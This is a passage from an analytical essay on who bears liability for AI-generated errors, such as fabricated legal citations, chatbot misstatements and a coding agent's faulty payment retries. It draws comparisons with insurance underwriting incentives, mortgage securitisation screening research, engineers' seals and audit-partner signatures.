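The rulings against Air Canada and Google held the companies responsible. When a lawyer files a document citing court decisions that an AI system made up, the court usually holds the person who signed it responsible.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, it contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. A copy from early May contained 1,398 decisions.

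Only some of the 2,184 entries involve a punished lawyer. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the American entries concern people who represented themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of those 587, or about one in five. Among lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, but these amounts include both fines and the other side's legal fees. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Some of the rise may have occurred because judges and opponents checked more often, and nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed.

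Lawyers have offered various excuses for faulty AI-generated citations. A Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern and was suspended for a year and a day, though the disciplinary judge put most of the suspension on hold. A New York lawyer blamed computer viruses and had to pay $1,500. Others have said that the citations came from a reputable legal research product. In *Farris*, where the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a federal appeals court answered that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

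These excuses fail because, under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whichever tool or assistant produced the text. Honesty afterwards can reduce the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

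A strict rule for signatures suits citations better than code. A lawyer can confirm in a few minutes whether a case exists, and can refuse to file the document, but the payments engineer can't establish in ten minutes that a change is free of defects. A junior lawyer with too many briefs to check would be closer to the engineer's position, but a court applying Rule 11 would still look first to the signature.

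Some courts also consider the firm's responsibility. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases unchanged. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself. That seems fair, because the firm had taken precautions and he had unusual influence over them. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, by contrast, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm.

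Judges have begun to criticise lawyers for failing to notice errors in an opponent's AI-assisted filings. A Minneapolis court called it "troubling" that one lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, though it did not penalise him, the ABA Journal reports. He had gained nothing from his opponent's use of AI, and his client presumably has to pay for the extra checking.

### Statutes in Europe and California

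The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the rules cover products that go on the market after that date. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, an online legal tracker, describes the deadline as affecting companies worldwide. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later through an update it controls, which matters for AI systems that vendors revise every few months.

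The directive would do little for the payments customers, because it lets individuals claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. Companies cannot claim, and the rules exclude data used for professional purposes. So the payments company could not use the directive to recover its refunds from the vendor, nor could a European firm claim under it if its agent deleted its booking data, as PocketOS's agent did.

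The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Without it, negligence claims depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and its duty of human oversight comes close to a ban on nominal review. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, although a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of support.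 Code that contacts a bank is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the payments company could keep its quota without breaking this rule.

The oversight duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on the duty should check which date is in force. Even once it applies, the duty may do little for victims. In the Google case, LG München I observed that the Act only lets an injured party complain to a market regulator, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

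California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, and the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. The payments company could not argue that the agent decided by itself to resend the requests, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss or that someone else was partly at fault. The vendor could make the same arguments and point to the company's ten-minute reviews.

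### Treating an AI system as its deployer's agent

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for mistakes in summaries by writers it hires, and it is bound by contracts that its human agents sign in its name. If using AI for the same work removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI even where the AI was worse.

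Schneier and Sanders accept that some uses of AI, such as automated lawyers and doctors, may become unprofitable as a result. They write that the law does not require us to accommodate AI systems that are "fundamentally untrustworthy". They support this with an estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second. An error rate of 10% and five trillion searches a year give that figure only if every search produces a summary.

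Their comparison with human workers leaves the standard of care unclear. A doctor who gives harmful advice is liable for malpractice only if the advice was careless, but the Munich court ordered Google to stop without asking whether Google had been careless. If deployers had to pay for every mistake an AI system made, the law would be stricter with AI than with people. That could discourage a company from using a system that makes fewer mistakes than its staff. A court could avoid this by asking whether the work would have been careless if an employee had done it. The payments company is liable under that test, because a competent programmer knows that a slow reply from a bank doesn't mean the payment failed.

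Some of the legal objections concern the word "agent". *AI agent agency* points out that an AI system has no legal personality and can't be a legal agent, and that both the user and the companies that train, host and supply the system set rules for it. This weakens the analogy more than the conclusion, since Schneier and Sanders want the deployer to pay, not the machine. But it's a good reason to consider the vendor as well, because the vendor influences what the system does in ways the deployer can't control. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a vendor of software that screens job applicants. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the theory was that the vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools.

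The rule also depends on a court being able to find the deployer. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) includes a category of AI agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. According to the abstract, legal entities such as corporations have acted for two thousand years through human officeholders whom the law can question and replace. An anonymously released agent has no such officeholder.

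Schneier and Sanders's essay proposes a rule that makes the deployer of an AI system liable for its output. The rule works well for a payments company's customers, because the company is easy to find and they can recover damages without investigating how it divides up its work. One reader of the essay asked who would be liable if one AI model wrote a code change and another approved it. Under the rule, the deployer would still be liable, and an engineer's name on the approval would not help the company in court.

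The engineer's name still matters inside the company, because a judgment for the customers doesn't require the company to decide fairly between her and the manager. It could pay the refunds, dismiss her and keep the quota. In *Moffatt*, Rivers didn't need to find out who had set up the chatbot or how much time they had to test it, and the decision would have been the same if Air Canada had punished the wrong person. Liability gives the company a financial reason to find the real cause, because the next failure will cost it money too. But the managers who run the inquiry may care more about their own careers than about the company's next refund.

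The rule also works only to the extent that the deployer can pay. Air Canada could easily afford C$812, but a start-up whose agent causes millions of dollars of damage may go bankrupt before it pays, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again. A contract between the deployer and the vendor may shift part of the cost between them, but it doesn't help the injured party if neither has the money.

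### Missing evidence

Moffatt and the two publishers all won partly because someone had saved a copy of what the AI wrote. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The publishers had emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a later search, which mattered because Google's system was producing different text by the time of the hearing. A payments customer's bank statement proves the double charge but not its cause.

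Claimants who have to prove carelessness or a defect need to know what happened inside the system, and often nobody has a complete record. Jankov and Piernot (2026) note in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service tend to log inputs and outputs, but often not the version of the model, the documents it retrieved or the settings that shaped the result. The supplier may since have changed the model, so repeating the request proves little. Li, an actuary writing about insurance risks in *The new liability surface of AI agents*, also describes the record of what an agent did and why as thin.

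If a party fails to produce relevant evidence without a good explanation, a court can partly remedy the gap by assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Lawyers call this an *adverse inference*. The Civil Resolution Tribunal drew one against Air Canada. The airline was best placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been but offered no figure, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 each way. The new Product Liability Directive goes further by letting a court order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. Once the duty applies, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

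These rules work best when everyone knows that the evidence exists, as with Air Canada's price list. The payments company's manager might have set the quota only in a message or at a meeting, and the customers' lawyer may not know to ask for it. A company that expects lawsuits may even prefer not to write a quota down, because a written one helps to prove that the company was careless. The engineer is better off with a written record that she had to approve 48 changes a day, because it may be her best evidence if she loses her job and challenges the dismissal.

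## Evidence from underwriting and mortgage lending

Insurers and mortgage lenders keep a file on every risk they approve, so they can later see which approvals went wrong. Both industries let people approve risks when someone else will pay for the losses. Insurers have developed contracts to deal with this, and economists have used data on millions of mortgages to test whether lenders check less when they can pass a loss on.

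### What an underwriter does

An insurance underwriter decides whether to accept a risk and at what price. If a bakery wants fire insurance, she looks at the building, the ovens, the owner's past claims and what similar bakeries have cost the insurer. She can refuse, charge the usual premium, charge more, or insist on a sprinkler system. A written authority sets out what she may approve alone, perhaps buildings worth up to $2 million but no firework factories. She must refer anything else to someone more senior.

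The payments engineer has fewer options. She can't charge more for a risky change, and she has no written guidance on which changes are too risky for her to approve alone.

Insurers often hand underwriting to an outside firm, an arrangement called *delegated underwriting*. The firm finds customers and issues policies in the insurer's name, within limits set by a contract. It usually earns a percentage of the premiums as commission, while the insurer pays the claims.

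### Why commission can reward bad business

Suppose 100 shops apply for a policy that costs $1,000. Eighty are good risks, with average claims of $600, and twenty are bad risks, with average claims of $1,600. The outside firm, or agent, can tell them apart by spending $20 on each application. Refusing the bad risks avoids $12,000 of losses for $2,000 of checking, so the agent and the insurer are jointly better off if the agent checks.

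But the agent earns a 20% commission. If it sells to everyone without checking, it makes $20,000. If it checks and refuses the bad risks, it makes $14,000, because it loses twenty commissions and has to pay for the checking.

| Agent's terms | Agent earns, selling to all | Agent earns, checking | Insurer earns, selling to all | Insurer earns, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% commission | $20,000 | $14,000 | $0 | $16,000 |
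| 10% commission plus 40% of profit | $14,000 | $15,600 | $6,000 | $14,400 |
| 20% commission and a 40% share of each policy | $20,000 | $20,400 | $0 | $9,600 |

The second row adds a *profit commission*, a share of what is left after claims and ordinary commission. In the third row, the agent has a retention, which means it keeps 40% of the premiums, pays 40% of the claims, and earns commission on the rest. Either arrangement can make checking worthwhile for the agent, but the retention has to be large. With a 20% commission, the agent checks only if it keeps more than 37.5% of each policy. If it kept 5%, it would still make $160 on every bad policy.

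A profit commission can fail to encourage checking when it matters most, because the agent usually shares in profits but not in losses. Suppose half of the 100 applicants were bad risks. On the terms in the second row, the agent would make $10,000 by selling to everyone and only $9,000 by checking, even though selling to everyone would lose the insurer $20,000. An agent with the 40% retention would still check. Some contracts reduce the problem by setting a bad year's losses against the next year's profit commission.

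Insurers also control what agents may do. Referral limits require agents to pass the largest and most unusual risks to the insurer. In a file audit, the insurer reads a sample of applications to see whether the agent asked the right questions and stayed within its authority. An audit can reveal carelessness before any claim arrives, but it deters carelessness only if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains by not checking. Under the first row's terms, an agent that doesn't check gains $6,000, or $300 for each bad policy. If the insurer reads one file in ten, it has to charge more than $3,000 for each bad policy it finds.

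A *clawback* makes the agent repay commission if the business turns out badly. Recovering the $200 on every bad policy would not be enough in this example, because an agent that sold to everyone would repay $4,000 and keep $16,000, more than it would make by checking. Clawbacks can also come too late, because some claims surface years after the sale, when the agent may have spent the money or gone out of business. A company that took back a manager's bonus after a software failure would have the same two problems.

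### Mortgages just above and below a score of 620

This arithmetic shows what an agent stands to gain, but not whether people respond to that temptation. Mortgage lenders face a similar one. In *securitisation*, a firm called a sponsor or securitiser buys many loans, pools them and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. The lender gets its money back quickly, and the investors lose if borrowers stop paying. The securitised share of US subprime mortgage lending, which is lending to riskier borrowers, rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

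Lenders may choose to sell their worst loans, so comparing sold loans with kept ones would be misleading. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) instead looked for a natural experiment, in which an arbitrary rule treats similar people differently. They used the FICO credit score, which ranks borrowers by how likely they are to miss payments, with higher scores for safer borrowers. They argued that investors were much more willing to buy loans to people who scored 620 or more.

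A borrower with a credit score of 621 is almost identical to one with a score of 619, and if anything slightly safer. If lenders checked both equally carefully, the borrower with 621 should default no more often. But a lender who expects to sell the loan has less reason to check carefully.

Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006 and later securitised. They focused on *low-documentation* loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. Their December 2008 draft reports about twice as many of these loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above the cutoff were also more likely to default within two years, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or 10% to 25% of the average default rate of about 5%. Interest rates and the size of the loan relative to the house's value hardly changed at the cutoff.

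Their explanation depends on what investors can see. A credit score is hard information, which is easy to pass on, while a borrower's job security is soft information, which a loan officer has to work to discover and can't easily prove to a buyer. Investors don't pay for soft information, so a lender who plans to sell has little reason to collect it. Loans with full documentation fit this account, because complete records of income and assets left less soft information to find. These loans had a different cutoff, at 600, where the number of securitised loans also doubled, but defaults did not change significantly.

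### Whose rule was it?

The comparison is valid only if the credit score cutoff of 620 mattered solely because it made loans easier to sell. In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) argue that lenders also used the cutoff to decide how carefully to check applicants.

They trace the cutoff to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers with credit scores above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed review" of those below 620. Contracts required lenders that sold loans to the two companies to follow their guidelines. The companies also built the cutoffs into underwriting software that much of the industry used. A lender might therefore look harder at a borrower with a score of 619 than at one with 620,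 even if both loans were equally easy to sell.

Bubb and Kaufman show that such a rule can make sense for a lender that keeps every loan. In their model, a fraction *x* of borrowers with a given score repay, and the rest default without paying anything. A detailed review costs a fraction *c* of the loan and catches a fraction *s* of the defaulters. It is worth doing when

(1 − x) · s > c

Suppose that 5% of borrowers at a given credit score would default, and that a review costs 1% of the loan and catches a fifth of the defaulters. At that score the review saves as much as it costs, so the lender should review everyone with a lower score and nobody with a higher one. The default rate would then be about 4% just below the cutoff and about 5% just above it, which is nearly a quarter higher, even though the lender bears the whole loss in both groups.

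To test which account was right, they used data that included loans the lenders had kept. Among loans of ordinary size made between 2003 and 2007, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from about 23%. The share of loans that lenders sold did not rise there, and if anything fell by 0.6 percentage points. The cutoff was still visible in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had almost stopped.

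Bubb and Kaufman also applied the original method to only the loans that lenders kept. There were about 40% more of these loans just above 620 than just below, and the loans just above had a default rate 6.5 points higher. By the original reasoning, that would suggest that *keeping* loans makes lenders careless.

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) reply in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* that securitisation did affect checking, but in the subprime market for low-documentation loans. They argue that researchers should study loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac separately from those for private investors. They say Bubb and Kaufman combined the two, which hid the change in how easily lenders could sell loans. In *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*, Keys, Piskorski and colleagues (2013) report that private low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 were more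 likely to sell than those just below, and sold over a month faster.

The dispute is partly about how to classify unsold loans. These loans aren't labelled with the market they were meant for, so Keys and his co-authors assigned each one to a market using a statistical estimate based on its characteristics. Bubb and Kaufman object that the markets overlapped. At least 18% of the ordinary-sized loans in their data had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to a private securitiser at another. They add that the amount of documentation depends on how strictly a lender checks, so studying only low-documentation loans can distort the comparison.

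The two sides also disagree about the effects of laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues found that the differences at a credit score of 620 shrank while the laws made loans harder to sell, and returned once the states had weakened them. Bubb and Kaufman answer that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, which could change defaults by itself. In their data, the share of loans that lenders sold didn't fall in either state.

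Bubb and Kaufman seem to be right about the method. A cutoff that affects both how carefully lenders check and how easily they sell cannot show how much one depends on the other. Selling loans may still have affected how carefully lenders checked. Bubb and Kaufman themselves conclude that large buyers could partly control this checking. The buyers' methods resembled an insurer's: written guidelines, audits, forced repurchase of bad loans and the threat of ending the contract. Fannie Mae used the last of these on the subprime lender New Century, but only in March 2007, after house prices had begun to fall.

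### Time spent on each application

Default rates are an indirect measure of care because they also depend on house prices and jobs. In *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?*, Choi and Kim (2020) instead measured the days between a mortgage application and its approval, using a test that did not depend on credit scores.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy only loans below a size limit, which was $417,000 in most of the country in 2007. Lenders sold larger loans, called jumbo loans, to private investors until that market collapsed in late 2007. After that, lenders expected to keep any new jumbo loans they made, but they could still sell smaller ones.

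Before the collapse, processing time did not obviously jump at the limit. Choi and Kim found that afterwards lenders spent about 20 extra days on jumbo loans in 2008 and about 10 in 2009. The gap widened more at banks that had relied on selling their loans, as the moral-hazard explanation predicts, and at banks with little capital, which could least afford to keep a bad loan.

This is stronger evidence than the jump at 620, although it comes from a financial crisis. Lenders might have become more worried about large loans for other reasons, and people who still wanted jumbo loans might have been riskier borrowers. Choi and Kim checked a matched set of loans for signs of riskier borrowers and found none. Choi and Kim can't show how much of the extra time went into useful checking, and some of it may have been waiting.

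*Screen More, Sell Later* (Adelino, Wei and Zhao, 2025) compares processing times and default rates for about 8.5 million privately securitised mortgages from 2002 to 2007, which took 29 days to process on average. Loans that looked riskier on paper took slightly longer. But among loans that looked alike on paper, those that took longer defaulted less often. Default rates were about 0.6 percentage points lower for loans processed in four weeks than for those processed in one, and about one point lower for loans that took eight weeks or more. This suggests that lenders used at least some of the time to learn things the records don't show.

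They also found that lenders took longer over low-documentation loans just below 620. The raw difference was about three days for one class of loans and one day for subprime loans. This shows that lenders checked loans differently on either side of the cutoff, but both sides of the earlier dispute would expect that.

### Keeping 5% of the risk

After the financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires a sponsor to retain at least 5% of the credit risk in the loans it securitises. The detailed rule that regulators published (Federal Register, 2014) allows several ways to comply, and *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2018) describes the main ones. A sponsor can keep 5% of every class of security in the pool (a *vertical* interest), keep the part that takes the first losses, worth 5% of the whole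 (a *horizontal* interest), or combine the two. It may not hedge the retained risk or pass it on, except as the rule allows.

A holder's losses depend heavily on whether its 5% is vertical or horizontal. Ignoring the gap between face value and market value, suppose a $100 million pool loses $4 million. The holder of a vertical 5% loses $200,000, while the holder of a horizontal 5% loses the whole $4 million. If the pool loses $20 million, the vertical holder loses $1 million and the horizontal holder loses $5 million. The horizontal holder has a strong reason to prevent the first losses, but no further stake once losses pass $5 million.

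A vertical 5% stake is also small by the standard of the review model, in which someone who bears 4% of the loss doesn't check at all. The duty to keep it falls on the sponsor, but usually the lender meets the borrower, so the rule relies on sponsors to refuse carelessly made loans or pay less for them.

Many loans are exempt from the rule. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, it exempts "qualified residential mortgages", whose definition follows a consumer-protection standard and includes no minimum down payment. Furfine cites Floros and White, who question why the definition ignores credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value, since both help to predict default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac comply in their own way. These exemptions make it hard to test the rule on home loans, so Furfine studied mortgages on commercial property such as shops, offices and warehouses.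 About 60% of that market was exempt, so Furfine could compare exempt loans with a large group subject to the rule.

Furfine measured how the two groups changed when the rule took effect, then attributed the difference between those changes to the rule.

| Measure | Estimated effect of the 5% rule |
|---|---|
| Interest rate | 0.47 percentage points higher |
| Loan as a share of the property's value | 3.6 percentage points lower |
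| Property's income relative to loan payments | Higher by 26% of the payments |
| Risk retained | About three times as much as before |

Loans under the rule also ran into trouble less often than similar-looking exempt loans, which suggests that lenders or sponsors had checked more carefully as well as lending less against each building. But the safer loans carried a higher rate, which adds about $4,700 a year in interest on a loan of $1 million. Furfine does not establish whether the added safety was worth the extra interest.

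This is the most direct evidence on the rule, and it favours retention, but it has two weaknesses. Lenders hurried to securitise loans in the months before the rule began. If they hurried the riskiest ones through, later loans would look safer even if nobody had become more careful. The 2018 draft also covers the new loans for only a short time, before a serious downturn had tested them.

Commercial mortgages are also unusual because specialist investors had long bought the riskiest part of each pool and examined the loans first. The risk-retention rule lets these investors hold the required 5% stake in the sponsor's place. The same rule might have less effect where nobody already had money at stake or the skill to assess the risk.

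Some economists think a fixed 5% retention rule is the wrong remedy. Furfine cites theoretical work by Pagès, who argues that one percentage cannot suit assets with very different risks. A retained share large enough to make a firm careful could also ruin it. Furfine also cites Willen, who argues that financial firms held too much property risk before the crisis, so a retention rule would have made their position worse.

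### From loans to code

| | Delegated insurance | Securitised mortgages | The payments company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who originates the risk | The outside agent | The lender or its broker | The coding agent, at the pace the manager sets |
| Who approves it | The outside agent, within written limits | The lender | The engineer, in ten minutes |
| Who gains from volume | The outside agent | The lender and the sponsor | The manager and the company |
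| Who holds the loss | The insurer | Mostly the investors | The company, and customers until the refund |
| When the loss appears | When claims arrive, sometimes years later | When borrowers stop paying, often months later | When a rare condition occurs, such as a slow bank |

The manager is in the position of the insurance agent or the lender, so the mortgage evidence is relevant to his choices. It does not justify putting more of the loss on the engineer, who is like a clerk in the lender's office with a daily target.

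Software also has hard and soft information. It is easy to show anyone that a test passed, but much harder to show that somebody understood what happens when the bank is slow to respond.

Risk is harder to price in software development than in conventional insurance, which limits the comparison. An underwriter can look up what thousands of similar policies have cost and charge riskier customers more. Software teams seldom record what each change later cost them, and few changes are alike. Insurers that sell cover for AI failures have to work with the same limited records.

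The shortage of data also limits what a company can learn about its own reviews. Keys and colleagues reported a gap at a credit score of 620 of between half a percentage point and one point, on a 5% default rate. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a one-point gap takes more than 8,000 cases on each side, and a half-point gap takes about 32,000. Bashi AI, the start-up whose approvals Manji studied, merged 786 changes in twelve weeks. At that pace, it would need about five years to detect even a one-point gap.

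Even with enough changes, a team would have to decide which change caused each failure. A mortgage file shows who made the loan and when the borrower stopped paying, but a double charge may happen only when a bank is slow and two changes, made months apart by different people, are both in place.

Insurers count on most customers not having a fire in the same week. Mortgage investors' losses did arrive together when the US housing market crashed. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues describe how average house prices had fallen more than 30% from their peak by the end of 2008. If a coding agent wrote the same faulty retry code for hundreds of companies, the losses would be more like those from that crash than those from scattered fires.

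Referral limits and file audits require much less data than setting prices. The payments company could state in writing that no engineer may approve a change to payment code alone, whatever the quota. A senior engineer could also reread a few approved changes each month and ask how long each review took. If every answer was ten minutes, the company would have discovered the quota before a customer was charged twice.

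## Evidence from engineers, auditors and doctors

Bridge engineers already work under written limits on what they may approve. In the United States a state board licenses them, and local authorities often accept plans only with a licensed engineer's *seal*, a stamp showing the engineer's name and licence number. Auditors sign for accounts that a team has checked, and doctors answer for care that nurses and laboratories help to provide. Each profession enforces responsibility differently. Engineering boards restrict who may sign, audit regulators publish the signer's name, and patients can sue.

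### The engineer's seal

Engineers may seal only work of which they were in *responsible charge*. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines this as taking an active part from conception to completion, and making the engineering decisions personally or supervising the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings doesn't count if the engineer had no part in the design. By this definition, the payments engineer could not have sealed the agent's code even after an hour's review, because she first saw it when it was finished.

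North Carolina's licensing board rewrote its version of the responsible charge rule in May 2024. In *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, the board's lawyer, Tripp (2024), explains that signers must have and use the authority to change or reject work while others are still doing it. They must also know the project's limits, be able to answer detailed questions about its design, and keep records that prove they were in charge. Under the old rule, engineers could take charge only of their own employees' work. The new rule lets them supervise subcontractors too, but hiring people is not enough to meet it.

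Tripp repeats a ten-question test that a former board member devised. The questions include whether the signer can require changes, was involved from start to finish, and spent enough time during the work to understand the details. The payments engineer could answer yes only to the first of these.

The North Carolina board extended the rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Signers must control the data that goes into an AI system and be able to reproduce its output without AI. In a less strict national statement on AI, NCEES, the council of state boards that writes the licensing exams, asks for independent checks of the output. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent that statement to engineers in January 2026 but had not made it a rule, according to its *Responsible Use of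 Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026).

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board judges the conduct of an environmental engineer who has lost the mentor who used to check drafts to retirement. The engineer uses an AI system to draft a report and a set of plans, then checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations. The board found that the engineer had kept control of the report, though it criticised the handling of the client's confidential data and the lack of citations. It found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans.

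The engineer reviewed both documents only after the AI had drafted them, so the board can't have been applying NSPE's definition literally. It seems to have looked instead at how thorough each review was. The engineer had also been observing the site for over a year, so knew what the report ought to contain. On this reading, a late review can be enough if the reviewer knows the subject and has time to do it properly. The board did not consider whether somebody should have replaced the mentor.

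State boards punish people for signing work they did not control. The North Carolina board's newsletter, *The North Carolina Bulletin* (2025), lists a year of disciplinary cases, none of which mentions AI. In seven of them, an engineer or surveyor had sealed work without being in charge of it or had supervised it inadequately. The board reprimanded six and fined them $2,000 to $5,000 each, the upper figure being the most it can fine an engineer. It revoked the licence of the seventh, who had also violated a board order and failed to cooperate with the investigation. In one case, inadequate supervision was the only violation listed, and the fine was $2,500. So a board can penalise nominal review even where it reports no defect in the work. These cases don't show how many improper seals go unnoticed, or whether the rule makes buildings safer.

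The rule also doesn't cover the signer's manager. According to a notice in the Florida Administrative Register, responsible charge concerns engineering decisions, not management control. A manager who sets an impossible deadline is therefore not in responsible charge of the plans, and an engineer who gives in and seals them must answer to the board. But the rule makes it easier for the engineer to refuse. The manager can't have an unlicensed person seal the plans instead, and another licensed engineer who sealed them without proper control would be breaking the same rule.

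### Why software has no seal

From 2013, American software engineers could take a licensing exam in their own field, but hardly any did. NCEES reports that 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, and NCEES stopped offering it after April 2019. According to IEEE-USA InSight, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass an exam in engineering fundamentals, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background.

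Few people had a reason to take the exam, because most software jobs don't require a licence. Even in traditional engineering, NSPE counts 53 US states and territories that exempt some engineers from licensing, and it wants to end these exemptions. Many of the exemptions cover people who work on their employer's own products, as the payments engineer does.

Computer scientists also disagreed about whether licensing made sense. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that supporters wanted it for safety-critical systems, where errors could cause unacceptable losses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, withdrew from a joint committee that it thought had become too closely associated with licensing. According to Communications of the ACM, the ACM's council called the effort "misguided" because it rested on the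 assumption that the licensing system for professional engineers would suit software.

Pace is another difficulty. An engineer may seal a bridge design once, after months of work, while the payments engineer approves 48 changes a day. A company could still reserve something like a seal for the few changes that can do serious damage. NSPE now argues that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Payment code would probably fall outside that proposal, because a double charge costs people money but rarely endangers them.

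### Naming the partner who led the audit

An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them, but the company pays the auditor. An auditor who refuses to approve the accounts may lose a client, while investors bear most of the loss if the accounts are wrong. One partner leads each audit. In the United States that partner signs the report in the firm's name, and until 2017 the public usually didn't learn who the partner was.

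The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), suggested in 2009 that audit partners sign audit reports in their own names, partly because it believed signing makes people feel more accountable. According to *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019), audit firms objected that partners already had reputations to protect and inspectors to satisfy. The firms also feared that partners worried about lawsuits would carry out unnecessary procedures, and that investors would think one person was responsible for a team's work. As a compromise, since 31 January 2017 firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing.

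A working party of the British accountancy body ICAEW also disagreed over whether people take more care when they sign in their own names.

Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the company's accounts. One common sign is *abnormal accruals*, accounting adjustments larger than expected for the company's business, which may mean that managers are manipulating profits. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* reports that Carcello and Li (2013), using this and other measures, found that British audits improved after partners had to sign personally. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) studied the same change in the Netherlands. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) examined the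 American version, as did Cunningham and colleagues.

| Study | What changed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | UK partners signed personally | Earlier UK audits; US and other European companies | Better on several measures; higher fees |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch partners signed personally | Earlier Dutch audits; UK companies | No substantial change |
| Burke and colleagues | A form named US partners | The year before | Better audits, higher fees, shorter delays |
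| Cunningham and colleagues | A form named US partners | The year before; companies the change did not affect | No clear effect on eight of nine measures |

The two American studies disagree mainly because they made different comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues also found that several measures improved from one year to the next, but they then compared these changes with those in two other groups: companies that had already been naming their partners at shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule began. After this comparison, they could no longer attribute the improvement to the rule. The only measure that still improved was how promptly companies reported bad news compared with good news. This is weak evidence, because nine independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 37% chance of producing at least one. Audit fees rose by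 about 4% relative to the first group, but not clearly relative to the second.

Cunningham and colleagues studied only the first year and could not rule out small benefits. For each measure without a clear effect, they could rule out an effect larger than a third of the typical spread between companies.

A personal signature might work better than a name on a form, which would explain the British result but not the Dutch one. Another explanation, which *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* attributes to Cunningham and colleagues, is that American auditors already faced strict regulation and the threat of lawsuits, so publishing their names added little. This fits the experiment in which imposed accountability made no difference to professional pilots.

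An audit partner also has far more control than the payments engineer, because the partner plans the audit and directs the team. If naming someone with that much control has at most a modest effect, the payments company shouldn't expect much from displaying the engineer's name more prominently.

### Doctors whom some patients could not sue

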